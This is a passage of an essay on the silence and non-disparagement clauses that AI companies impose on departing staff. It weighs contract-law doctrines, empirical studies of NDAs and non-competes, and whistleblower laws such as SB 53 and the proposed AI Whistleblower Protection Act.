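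*Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (Texas Law Review, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. It discusses *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court overrode a California rule that often treated consumer contracts as unconscionable if they barred customers from suing as a group. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the rule really rested on public policy, and the article largely agrees. It adds that decisions like California's could end up undermining the consumer protection that motivated them. Courts that called Carl's contract unconscionable might similarly undermine Ruth's protection, because if the word can apply to a deal that suited the employee perfectly, people can no longer learn much from it about how a company treated its employee.

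Some philosophical accounts of the doctrine seem easier to extend. Critics often call the doctrine paternalistic, because judges use it to save adults from their own choices. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin answers that a court can have a different motive. Suppose a friend buys a piano for £20 from a widow who needs cash that day, then asks you to help him carry it home. You can refuse because you don't want to help him take advantage of her, without thinking that she is a fool. Shiffrin thinks that a court may refuse to help with an exploitative contract for the same reason.

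If so, a judge should have at least as much reason to refuse to help silence Carl. Nobody exploited him, but the company would be asking the judge to punish him for telling patients that a program might kill them. It is hard to see why she should mind helping to exploit an employee more than helping to endanger strangers.

But Shiffrin also says that a court's freedom to refuse enforcement doesn't settle whether it should refuse. People who live together often have to help each other do things they disapprove of, and nobody would have much freedom if judges enforced only the contracts they admired. The judge would have to weigh the danger to patients against the company's reasons for secrecy, much as she would under the public policy defence. Her reluctance also doesn't give the patients standing to bring Carl's contract before her, and she could refuse to enforce it without deciding whether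 the company owed them anything.

Cornell (2015), in *A Complainant-Oriented Approach to Unconscionability and Contract Law*, calls Shiffrin's account "state-oriented" and focuses instead on the person who complains of a broken promise. Suppose a driver finds you stranded in the desert and makes you promise him $50,000 for a lift. If you later pay him only $500, you may have broken your word, but he is hardly in a position to complain. Cornell argues that someone can breach an obligation without giving anyone a valid complaint, and that contract law is concerned with complaints rather than with enforcing obligations as such.

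This describes Ruth's case well. If she phones the hospitals, the company can't fairly complain, because of how it got her promise. She might still feel bound by her word, and a court can't do much about that.

In Carl's case, the argument also requires showing that the company was wronging the patients, which is what unconscionability was supposed to help prove. Carl could say that the company can't complain about losing its power to keep patients in danger, just as a burglar can't complain when his lookout breaks a promise not to call the police. But that seems right to me about the burglar only because we already know he was wronging the people in the house. Cornell's separate view that people can be wronged through a wrong to somebody else doesn't help Carl, because the company didn't wrong him.

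Even if the argument worked, it would only take away the company's complaint against Carl, without giving the patients one of their own. So Shiffrin and Cornell each give judges another reason not to enforce some contracts of silence, but neither account of unconscionability gives the public standing to object to one.

### What Ruth's defence can do for the patients

The patients still benefit if Ruth wins, because she can then warn them. But they depend on her to raise the defence. If she would rather keep her shares and avoid a dispute, nobody else can plead in court that the company treated her badly. The same is true of duress, which makes a contract voidable only by the person under threat.

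Her defence could also help anyone who wants to publish what she says. Garfield points out that a claim for interfering with a contract, like the one CBS feared over Jeffrey Wigand's interview, depends partly on whether the contract is enforceable. A newspaper therefore has less to fear from printing Ruth's story than Carl's.

How much companies change their behaviour depends on whether courts that strike down a clause still enforce the rest of the contract. In a footnote about clauses that an employer knows are illegal, Mosk wrote that judges should be reluctant to delete the clause and enforce the rest. OpenAI would have had more reason to leave out its ban on criticism if including it could have made the waiver of lawsuits unenforceable too.

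The doctrine probably helps outsiders most by pushing companies to pay for silence instead of threatening people into it. If 200 people leave a company in a year, paying each of them $50,000 for a promise of silence costs $10 million. Most companies wouldn't spend that on people with little to reveal, so most departing employees would be free to say that the company was careless or moving too fast. But the company could still afford to pay generously for the silence of the few who knew something specific and alarming.

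## Do silence clauses keep risks hidden if nobody enforces them?

Contract law aside, OpenAI says in its defence that it never took back anyone's vested equity, and nobody has produced a case in which it did. People who leave AI companies also have many other reasons to keep quiet. They have friends who still work there, they may want a job at a competitor that dislikes leakers, and many of them presumably think the company is doing a decent job. If they would have said nothing anyway, the clause, though ugly, did not harm the public.

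A lack of enforcement is weak evidence that silence clauses don't keep risks hidden. If a clause frightens every employee into silence, the company has no breach to punish, so there are as few lawsuits as when employees ignore a clause the company never enforces. To distinguish these cases, we need to compare what people say with and without the threat.

### What workers say when the threat weakens

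After the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois unintentionally created a test of silence clauses by passing laws that stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020, and New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied the laws' effect on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. Their main analysis uses about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

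The legislatures that restricted silence clauses had also passed other measures against harassment, which may have improved workplaces, so the researchers couldn't simply compare California before and after its law changed. Instead, they compared industries, because silence clauses are much more common in some than in others. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 41 per cent of those in construction had signed one, compared with 70 per cent in professional and technical services. If the clauses had been suppressing complaints, ratings should have fallen most in the industries where the largest share of workers had signed. The researchers then subtracted any similar pattern in states that hadn't changed their laws.

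Ratings did fall, by an estimated 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had signed relative to one where nobody had. In an average industry about 60 per cent had signed, so the drop is about 0.16 stars from an average of 3.48, or just under 5 per cent. The estimate is about 6 per cent in the final version of the study, published in a scientific journal in 2026, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent, though only about one review in 50 had mentioned it in the earlier data. The section on a job's drawbacks grew about 8 per cent longer, while the section on its advantages stayed the same length.

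In the 2022 version, most of the change came from people who had never posted a review before, and reviewers became less likely to hide details such as their job titles. This suggests that the clauses had silenced some people. Over 100 employers had sued to make Glassdoor identify reviewers, but most of those suits failed.

Sockin and colleagues also mention Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large tech company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had remembered signing a non-disclosure agreement as an intern. The company doesn't seem to have contacted her.

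The study applies only partly to AI. The Glassdoor reviewers it covered were mostly telling job seekers about bad workplaces, which any employee can describe, and the laws protected only talk about unlawful conduct. Some of the effect probably came from publicity. The researchers attribute 20 to 30 per cent of it to news coverage of silence clauses, and they found a similar but temporary drop in ratings after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the first of the laws. On the other hand, Glassdoor reviewers don't give their names, so someone who wants to warn the public about an AI company under her own name has more to fear from a clause than they did.

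Newspapers are a closer comparison. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of companies headquartered in the three states with coverage of companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws changed, journalists published more articles about companies in the three states, and the articles were more negative and more often cited employees or anonymous sources. The increase was in subjects such as lawsuits and crime. Financial news didn't change, which makes sense because the laws hadn't freed anyone to talk about finances.

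The increase in non-financial news came from firms with many employees and firms that already got a lot of attention. Holstead and colleagues suggest that large firms find it harder to work out who talked. A leading AI company gets plenty of attention, but if only six people have seen a worrying test result, its managers have few people to suspect. Weakening a silence clause might do less for those six than for a warehouse worker with 10,000 colleagues.

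Two other studies concern physical danger. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted significantly more federal safety inspections after states restricted the clauses. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that workplaces then became safer. If that holds up, silence had exposed people to injuries that their employers could have prevented. But a warning about a loose guard rail is easier to act on than most warnings about AI, because an inspector can see the rail and order the company to fix it.

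### Promises that no court would enforce

All these studies are about changes in the law. OpenAI's defence is slightly different, because the company says it had a power and never used it. Better evidence on unenforceable promises comes from non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor after they leave. California has refused to enforce these since 1872, and some other states refuse too, but employers there use them anyway. Starr (2019), in *Written Testimony for the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship*, estimated that 19 per cent of workers in such states sign one.

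Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers to study whether noncompete clauses affect people even when they can't be enforced. Workers who had signed one changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clause. They didn't seem to get fewer job offers than other workers, but they turned down offers from competitors and often gave the clause as an important reason.

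An earlier version of the paper, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), reports that over 40 per cent said the clause had been a factor in refusing a competitor's offer. Those who believed that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse because of it. Those whose employer had reminded them of the clause were 39 points more likely to, and once the researchers took reminders into account, beliefs about lawsuits mattered much less. Whether workers saw the clause as a barrier had no clear connection with how strict their state's law actually was.

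A survey like this can't prove that the clauses caused the behaviour, since people who sign them may differ from people who don't. About two-thirds of those who had ever signed one also said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave. But a recent experiment also suggests that the clauses affect behaviour. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two finance firms to randomise whether about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters included a non-compete clause. Leaving it out increased moves between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent. Many workers seemed not to know about the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended.

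Nobody could have overlooked OpenAI's exit letter, which was about as forceful as a reminder can be.

It's less clear how much of this applies to warnings. A weaker threat might be enough to stop someone from criticising a former employer, since doing so mostly brings trouble, while taking a job with a competitor usually brings more pay. But someone who thinks lives are at stake may defy a clause that she wouldn't defy for a raise. The studies give good reason to expect that an unenforced clause silences some people, but they don't show how many AI researchers it would silence.

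A company could try to solve the problem by telling people it won't enforce the clause. Prescott and Starr (2024) tested something similar with non-compete clauses in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*. They found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable, and then told some of them the truth. This changed what those employees believed and what they said they would do, but the clause still had some effect on their decisions.

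People who sign secret harassment settlements seem to live with a similar worry. In interviews described by the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026), survivors spoke of isolation, trouble finding jobs and fear of enforcement.

### What former OpenAI staff said after May 2024

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism, which created a rough test of the clause's effect. If the clause had been holding back warnings, some should have appeared soon afterwards.

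Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left a little over a year earlier, wrote on X within days that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement and a promise not to reveal it. He said he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. This is the clearest case of the contract keeping something hidden, because paragraph 10 had forbidden him to say this. OpenAI said the provision on cancelling equity dated from 2019, so the secrecy seems to have worked for years without the company cancelling any equity.

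Other disclosures are harder to credit to the release. On 4 June The New York Times published Kokotajlo's account of how Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. The test used an unreleased OpenAI model and didn't have approval from the safety board that the two companies had set up to review such things. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article came out. Kokotajlo had never signed the exit papers, so the release can't explain why he spoke. But if he had signed, the public might not have learned about the test, since outsiders couldn't easily have checked what happened and Microsoft's denial was wrong.

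The same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that after a major security incident he had warned the board that the company was badly protected against theft by foreign spies. A month later the Times reported that a hacker had got into the staff's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board about the break-in in April 2023 but had not told the public.

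Both stories might well have come out without the release. Aschenbrenner had been gone for only a few weeks, and the Times relied on two anonymous sources. A great many employees had known about the break-in for over a year, and they more likely kept quiet because of ordinary confidentiality obligations, which also bind current staff and which the release left in place.

The clause probably had even less to do with a July report in The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. Someone involved said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. The source was anonymous, and the events were only about two months old.

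William Saunders's Senate testimony is a better candidate. He left OpenAI in February 2024, when it was still using the old exit papers. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. That claim damages OpenAI's reputation, and the exceptions in the exit papers didn't mention legislators, so anyone who had signed them would have risked their equity by making it before OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Still, Saunders had signed the Right to Warn letter, so he might have been willing to testify anyway.

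If OpenAI kept its promise, employees who left later never had to sign the clause. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for it. He added that he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial, so the old clause might not have stopped him from saying so.

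The contract clearly kept people from learning that it existed, and it may have held back a few warnings about security and haste. Much of the most damaging information came from a man who hadn't signed and from people who wouldn't be named. Nobody who was released from the contract revealed that OpenAI was concealing an imminent disaster. That counts somewhat in the company's favour, though a contract can be unreasonable even if the danger never comes. But the release didn't cover everyone, so some of those who knew most may still have been unable to talk.

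### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar clause came to light at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She also said that in principle she wasn't allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, also over military work, posted the clause the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said it made no exemption for legally protected disclosures, and that he had formally complained about it in September without result.

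British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the clause's post-employment part from its terms for new hires; existing contracts did not change.

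Google could make much the same defence as OpenAI. Liguori and Kirsch both criticised it in public, so the clause didn't stop them. Some of their colleagues hadn't known about the clause, so it couldn't have deterred them. But someone thinking of giving a warning is likely to check her contract first. Two current employees spoke to The Washington Post about the clause anonymously because they feared action from the company. One doubted that it was enforceable, since British law already protects some disclosures in the public interest, but told the paper, as quoted by NDTV, "If it is not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

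The executive's promise probably helped, because it came from the only party that could sue Google's staff. That ought to be more reassuring than hearing about the law from researchers, as the employees in Prescott and Starr's study did. But an internal message doesn't amend anyone's contract, and a future executive might decide to enforce the clause. Employees asked Google to remove it from existing contracts so that they could be legally certain. The company may have needed time to redraft many agreements, but if it never meant to enforce the clause, it had little to lose by deleting it.

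### When the clause itself is secret

As far as anyone has reported, Kirsch could at least publish the words he objected to without breaking a separate promise to keep them secret. OpenAI's exit papers contained such a promise, and so did at least one agreement at Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded with a strong emphasis on safety.

About a month after OpenAI's release, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had come to think that this conflicted with its mission. He said it had been removing the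 terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anybody who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, who had signed the Right to Warn letter a month before, replied that his own agreement with Anthropic had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its terms or existence, though the company had now released him.

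The severance terms McCandlish described were milder than OpenAI's because they didn't threaten pay people had already earned. But the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way. In June 2024, anyone comparing the two companies would have known that OpenAI had bought its former employees' silence, but would have had no reason to think Anthropic had bought any.

Glassdoor readers had a similar problem, because silence clauses let worse employers pass for better ones. When the three states narrowed the clauses, ratings of firms in the same labour market spread further apart, and the drop was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings. Sockin and colleagues point out that the clauses hurt not only job seekers but also good employers, who find it harder to stand out. Similarly, an AI company that lets its former staff criticise it gets little credit for their silence if nobody can tell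 it from silence that other companies have paid for.

A secret clause does more damage than an open one. If everybody knows that a company's former employees have promised not to criticise it, a sensible person learns nothing from their silence. If the promise is secret, she takes their silence as reassurance, and may decide that it's safe to buy the company's product, to work there or, if she is a legislator, to leave the company alone.

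### Fifty people who know

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how badly she could go wrong. Suppose that 50 people at a company know about a danger, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of speaking publicly. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 per cent. If a secret clause reduces each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 per cent.

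An outsider who doesn't know about the clause will think somebody would almost certainly have warned of any danger. But when the danger is real, she will hear nothing 78 per cent of the time.

This assumes an extremely effective clause, which stops 19 in every 20 people who would have spoken. If it only halved each person's chance of speaking, to 5 per cent, there would still be a 92 per cent chance that somebody spoke. The Glassdoor results suggest an even weaker effect, since a 24 per cent rise in mentions of harassment means that about a fifth of them had been missing. An ordinary silence clause therefore probably can't hide something that 50 people know about if each decides separately whether to speak. OpenAI's clause put far more money at stake than most, but nobody has measured how many people it stopped.

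A clause matters more when few people know the secret. With three insiders instead of 50, lowering each person's chance of speaking from 10 to 5 per cent cuts the chance that anyone speaks from 27 to 14 per cent.

Insiders also don't decide independently. They have signed the same papers, they may consult the same few lawyers, and they watch what happens to the first person who talks. If all 50 would always make the same choice, there is only one decision, and the chance of hearing anything is 10 per cent instead of 99.5. If they form five groups of ten, and each group speaks or stays silent together, the chance is 41 per cent. So a company only has to frighten the few people the rest look to.

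The same dependence can work against the company. Liguori's interview prompted her former colleagues to read their contracts. Within two weeks, dozens of them were discussing the clause and Google had changed its terms for new hires. When one person speaking out makes others more likely to do so, a silence clause works mainly by deterring whoever would have gone first. Secrecy makes going first harder, because a former employee who can't mention her agreement can't easily find out how many others have signed one and would like to talk.

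## What can the public do about such a clause, and what is it owed?

Suppose Carl, the engineer who sold his silence for $5 million, keeps his promise, and a patient dies from a drug combination that the program missed. Her family later finds out about the contract. They can sue the company for selling hospitals a faulty program, but contract law gives them no remedy for Carl's silence. The public policy defence protects someone whom a company has sued for breaking a promise. Carl hasn't broken his, so no judge weighs the patients' safety against the company's interest in secrecy.

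If Carl spoke and the company sued him, the danger to patients would be his best argument, but he could drop it and settle without asking them. If he won, he wouldn't have to pay the company, but the family couldn't use the ruling to claim damages for the months he had kept quiet.

### Why outsiders can rarely sue

Contract law lets some outsiders sue. If a father hires a builder to repair his daughter's roof, she can usually enforce the contract, because they made it for her benefit. There is no similar rule for people whom a contract keeps uninformed.

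An outsider could instead ask a court to declare a clause void before anyone has broken it. In US federal court she would need "standing", which means an injury of her own that the company caused and that a ruling would probably put right. Someone who wants to know how carefully OpenAI tests its models shares that interest with everyone else, and judges tend to leave such grievances to the legislature. She would also have to show that a particular former employee would talk if the court released him from the clause.

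American law can recognise an outsider's complaint about somebody else's promise to keep quiet. In the Overbey case, Baltimore had paid a woman to keep quiet about her allegations against its police, and a local news site, the Baltimore Brew, sued alongside her. The appeals court held that the Brew had standing too, because the city's practice of buying silence interfered with the site's reporting.

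The Brew's right came from the First Amendment, which gives people some protection as listeners. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court let consumers challenge a state ban on advertising prescription drug prices, because they had a right to hear from pharmacists who wanted to advertise. This is very close to the public's claim that nobody should obstruct a willing speaker. But listeners have this right only against governments, such as Baltimore's or Virginia's, not against OpenAI.

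Until 2004, anyone could sue a private company on behalf of the general public under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which lets private people sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's attorney general can still sue without such a loss, so a Californian who objects to a contract that silences employees would probably do better to write to that office than to hire a lawyer.

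### Five laws on contracts of silence

Some legislators and regulators have gone further than judges. Florida passed its Sunshine in Litigation Act in 1990 (Florida Senate, *Sunshine in litigation; concealment of public hazards prohibited*, 2015). Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, prohibits obstructing whistleblowers (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* has protected whistleblowers since 1999. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 (EUR-Lex) sets out what member countries' laws must contain. California has a law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

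For people who never signed such a contract, the laws differ mainly in what they void or forbid, whom they let the employee tell, and who can enforce them.

| Law | What it voids or forbids | Whom the employee may tell | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act | Any part of a contract that conceals a "public hazard", or information that could help people protect themselves from one | Anyone | Any "substantially affected person", including the news media |
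| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any action that impedes someone from reporting a possible securities violation, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement | SEC staff | The SEC |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act, section 43J | Any term of an agreement with an employer, so far as it would stop a protected disclosure | The employer, a lawyer or an official regulator, and the public if further conditions hold | The worker |
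| The EU's Whistleblower Directive | Any waiver of the protections in the Directive, including by an arbitration agreement signed in advance | The employer or the authorities, and the public if further conditions hold | The worker, and national authorities against anyone who hinders a report |
| California's SB 53 | Any contract that prevents certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues able to act | Mainly the employee |

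Only Florida's Act lets the people at risk go to court themselves. The dead woman's family could ask a judge to declare Carl's promise void even though he is happy with it. If the company objected that the documents contained trade secrets, the judge would read them in private and release only what the public needed to know about the hazard. But a ruling wouldn't make Carl talk. The family would also have to know that the contract existed, and a clause like OpenAI's paragraph 10 could prevent that.

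### What counts as a danger

Florida's Act defines a public hazard as a product, person, procedure or other thing that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The Act therefore voids a promise to hide the prescription program's flaw once the program has killed somebody, but it doesn't apply if an engineer finds the flaw before it has hurt anyone, when a warning would do the most good. In a case about Ford's credit company, Judge Gross of a Florida appeals court narrowed the definition further, ruling that a financing practice that costs people only money isn't a public hazard. The Act therefore probably wouldn't void a promise to hide an AI agent that steals people's savings.

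Some harms from AI may already qualify. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT. If a court found that the product had injured users and was likely to injure more, a contract hiding this could be void wherever Florida law governed it. But a researcher worried about human extinction can't meet the test before the harm has happened.

British law can protect a worker who gives a warning before anyone is hurt. A disclosure qualifies for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The word "likely" could exclude some warnings, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) an employment appeal tribunal took the same word in a neighbouring clause to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a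 disaster at 5 per cent might seem to fail that test. She could reply that the law requires only that people are likely to be in danger, and that anyone facing a 5 per cent chance of disaster is already in danger.

The EU's Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report that her company hadn't done so. If she thinks the company has obeyed every rule but is about to do something terrible anyway, she has no breach to report.

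SB 53 fits her case better. It covers any "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A prescription program that killed ten patients would fall below that threshold. The model must also do the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. Nobody needs to have been harmed yet, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". A general feeling that her company is moving too fast wouldn't be enough.

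The ban on contracts also protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and discovers a danger would usually have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which is mainly about illegal conduct. It is unclear whether SB 53 covers people who have already left, because the definition mentions only "an employee". Excluding them would be strange in a law passed 16 months after OpenAI's exit papers became public, and a court might well read the ban to include contracts that a company asks people to sign as they leave.

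### Who hears the warning

SB 53 would have changed little in those papers. They already let a former employee take information to any state or federal agency, and SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist, an outside safety researcher or the people at risk. OpenAI could have kept its lifetime ban on public criticism, as long as it didn't stop covered staff from reporting to the people listed in the California law.

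A report made under SB 53 may never reach the public. The law exempts staff reports from California's public records act. The legislature acknowledged that this limits the public's right of access, but said that releasing the reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report about an unfixed security hole. It is less convincing three years later, if the hole has been fixed, yet the exemption has no end date. From 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual report on these disclosures, but it will contain only anonymous and aggregated information.

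Rule 21F-17 is narrower still, because it protects only communication with SEC staff about possible violations of securities law. It covers a warning about an AI danger mainly when a company may have misled investors.

In Britain a worker can sometimes go to a newspaper. She must reasonably believe that what she discloses is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally she must also meet one of three further conditions: she has already told her employer or an official regulator, she has reason to fear punishment if she tells them, or the law names no regulator for the problem and she reasonably expects her employer to destroy or hide the evidence. She doesn't have to meet any of these three when the failure is "exceptionally serious", as a danger to thousands of lives presumably would be.

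The EU's rules are similar. An employee may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think that reporting to them would bring retaliation or achieve little. She may also go public immediately if she reasonably believes that a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can reveal a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe that she must do so to expose the breach. These rules give her much of what the Right to Warn signatories asked AI companies to promise, but only for breaches of law.

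Another weakness of British law is that it voids a clause only "in so far as" it would stop a protected disclosure, so an employer loses nothing by writing one that is far too broad. Part of the lifetime ban at Google DeepMind was presumably void before any executive promised not to enforce it, but staff couldn't have learned this by reading their contracts.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, six weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit papers, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the allegation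 that OpenAI's agreements included penalties for employees who raised such concerns. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had changed its processes.

The release that Vox published allowed former employees to give information to agencies, so it doesn't fully support the complaint. But it also made them give up any money they might receive for doing so. The law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that when a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC may pay her between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. Someone who reports her former employer may never work in the industry again, and the chance of an award is meant to make that risk easier to take.

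In September 2023, the SEC had already fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 for nearly the same defect. Its separation agreements let departing employees report to the government but made them waive any whistleblower award. Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding people from reporting to the SEC, so the agency doesn't have to prove that a clause kept anyone quiet. This suggests that OpenAI had a legal problem, though perhaps not an expensive one. Monolith's fine was about a ninth of what Daniel Kokotajlo alone stood to lose by refusing to sign.

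No penalty, settlement or dismissal in OpenAI's case seems to have become public. The SEC usually investigates in private, so the lack of news doesn't show that it rejected the complaint. Debevoise's lawyers wrote in March 2026 that the agency had made enforcing the rule a lower priority. It still fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker in May 2026 for separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports.

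The complaint got the attention of Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against such agreements for a decade. On 1 August 2024 he sent Sam Altman a list of questions (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new ones. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it, though an employee shouldn't need her company's permission to tell the government about a danger.

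### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Grassley and five other U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). It has apparently been in committee ever since.

The bill would forbid an employer to punish someone for reporting an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation includes breaking federal law and failing to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would therefore protect an employee who reported a danger that no law yet addressed, and the lack of such protection was one of the Right to Warn signatories' complaints. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

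The bill would protect an employee who took her report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or somebody at the company with the power to deal with it. It would protect Senate testimony like William Saunders's, which OpenAI's exit papers did not. But it wouldn't protect someone who told a newspaper.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could win her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't require arbitration first. For a former OpenAI employee who had signed the 2024 release, this last protection might be worth more than the double pay.

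The ban on retaliation applies to punishment "because of" something the employee did. OpenAI's exit letter threatened everyone who left, before they had reported anything, so it might not have counted as retaliation. The ban on waivers would have made the threat unenforceable against someone who went to a senator, but people often keep unenforceable promises.

AI employees could lose protection they have now if a federal law replaced state AI rules without including something like Grassley's bill. California's ban on silencing safety staff is part of SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace many of them. Congress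 doesn't seem to have passed such a law. Grassley's bill contains no clause displacing state law, so employees could have its protections as well as California's.

### Do these laws treat the public as owed anything?

One way to tell whether such a clause wrongs the public is to ask who can object to it when the employee is content. Florida lets the patients challenge Carl's contract, which makes sense if they have a complaint of their own. Under British law, SB 53 and the proposed federal Act, most of the protection has no effect unless Carl uses it. The SEC can act without him, but it does so because a company has interfered with the flow of information to the SEC.

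The SEC can pay a whistleblower millions for a tip that helps it win a case, whatever her motive, while a British worker who goes to a newspaper for personal gain loses her legal protection. Motive hardly matters if the aim is to get good information to officials. British law also tests whether the worker was right to bypass officials and tell the public.

The British and European laws therefore fall in between. Both start from the employee's right not to suffer retaliation and favour reports to the authorities. But by letting her go to the public when the authorities fail, they recognise that ordinary people have an interest in hearing her that officials can't always satisfy.

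SB 53 treats safety staff as a source for regulators, but it imposes other duties that seem to be for the public. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, and no developer of such models may make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A member of the public can't enforce these duties or release the company from them, so she doesn't have much of a right by the features Nicolas Cornell uses to recognise one.

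She may still be quite well protected. An attorney general can demand documents and hire experts, whereas most patients would never hear of Carl's contract or have the money to challenge it. But if the official ignores the report, the people at risk have no complaint that a court would hear, and they probably won't find out that anybody tried to warn them.

### What would it take to put things right?

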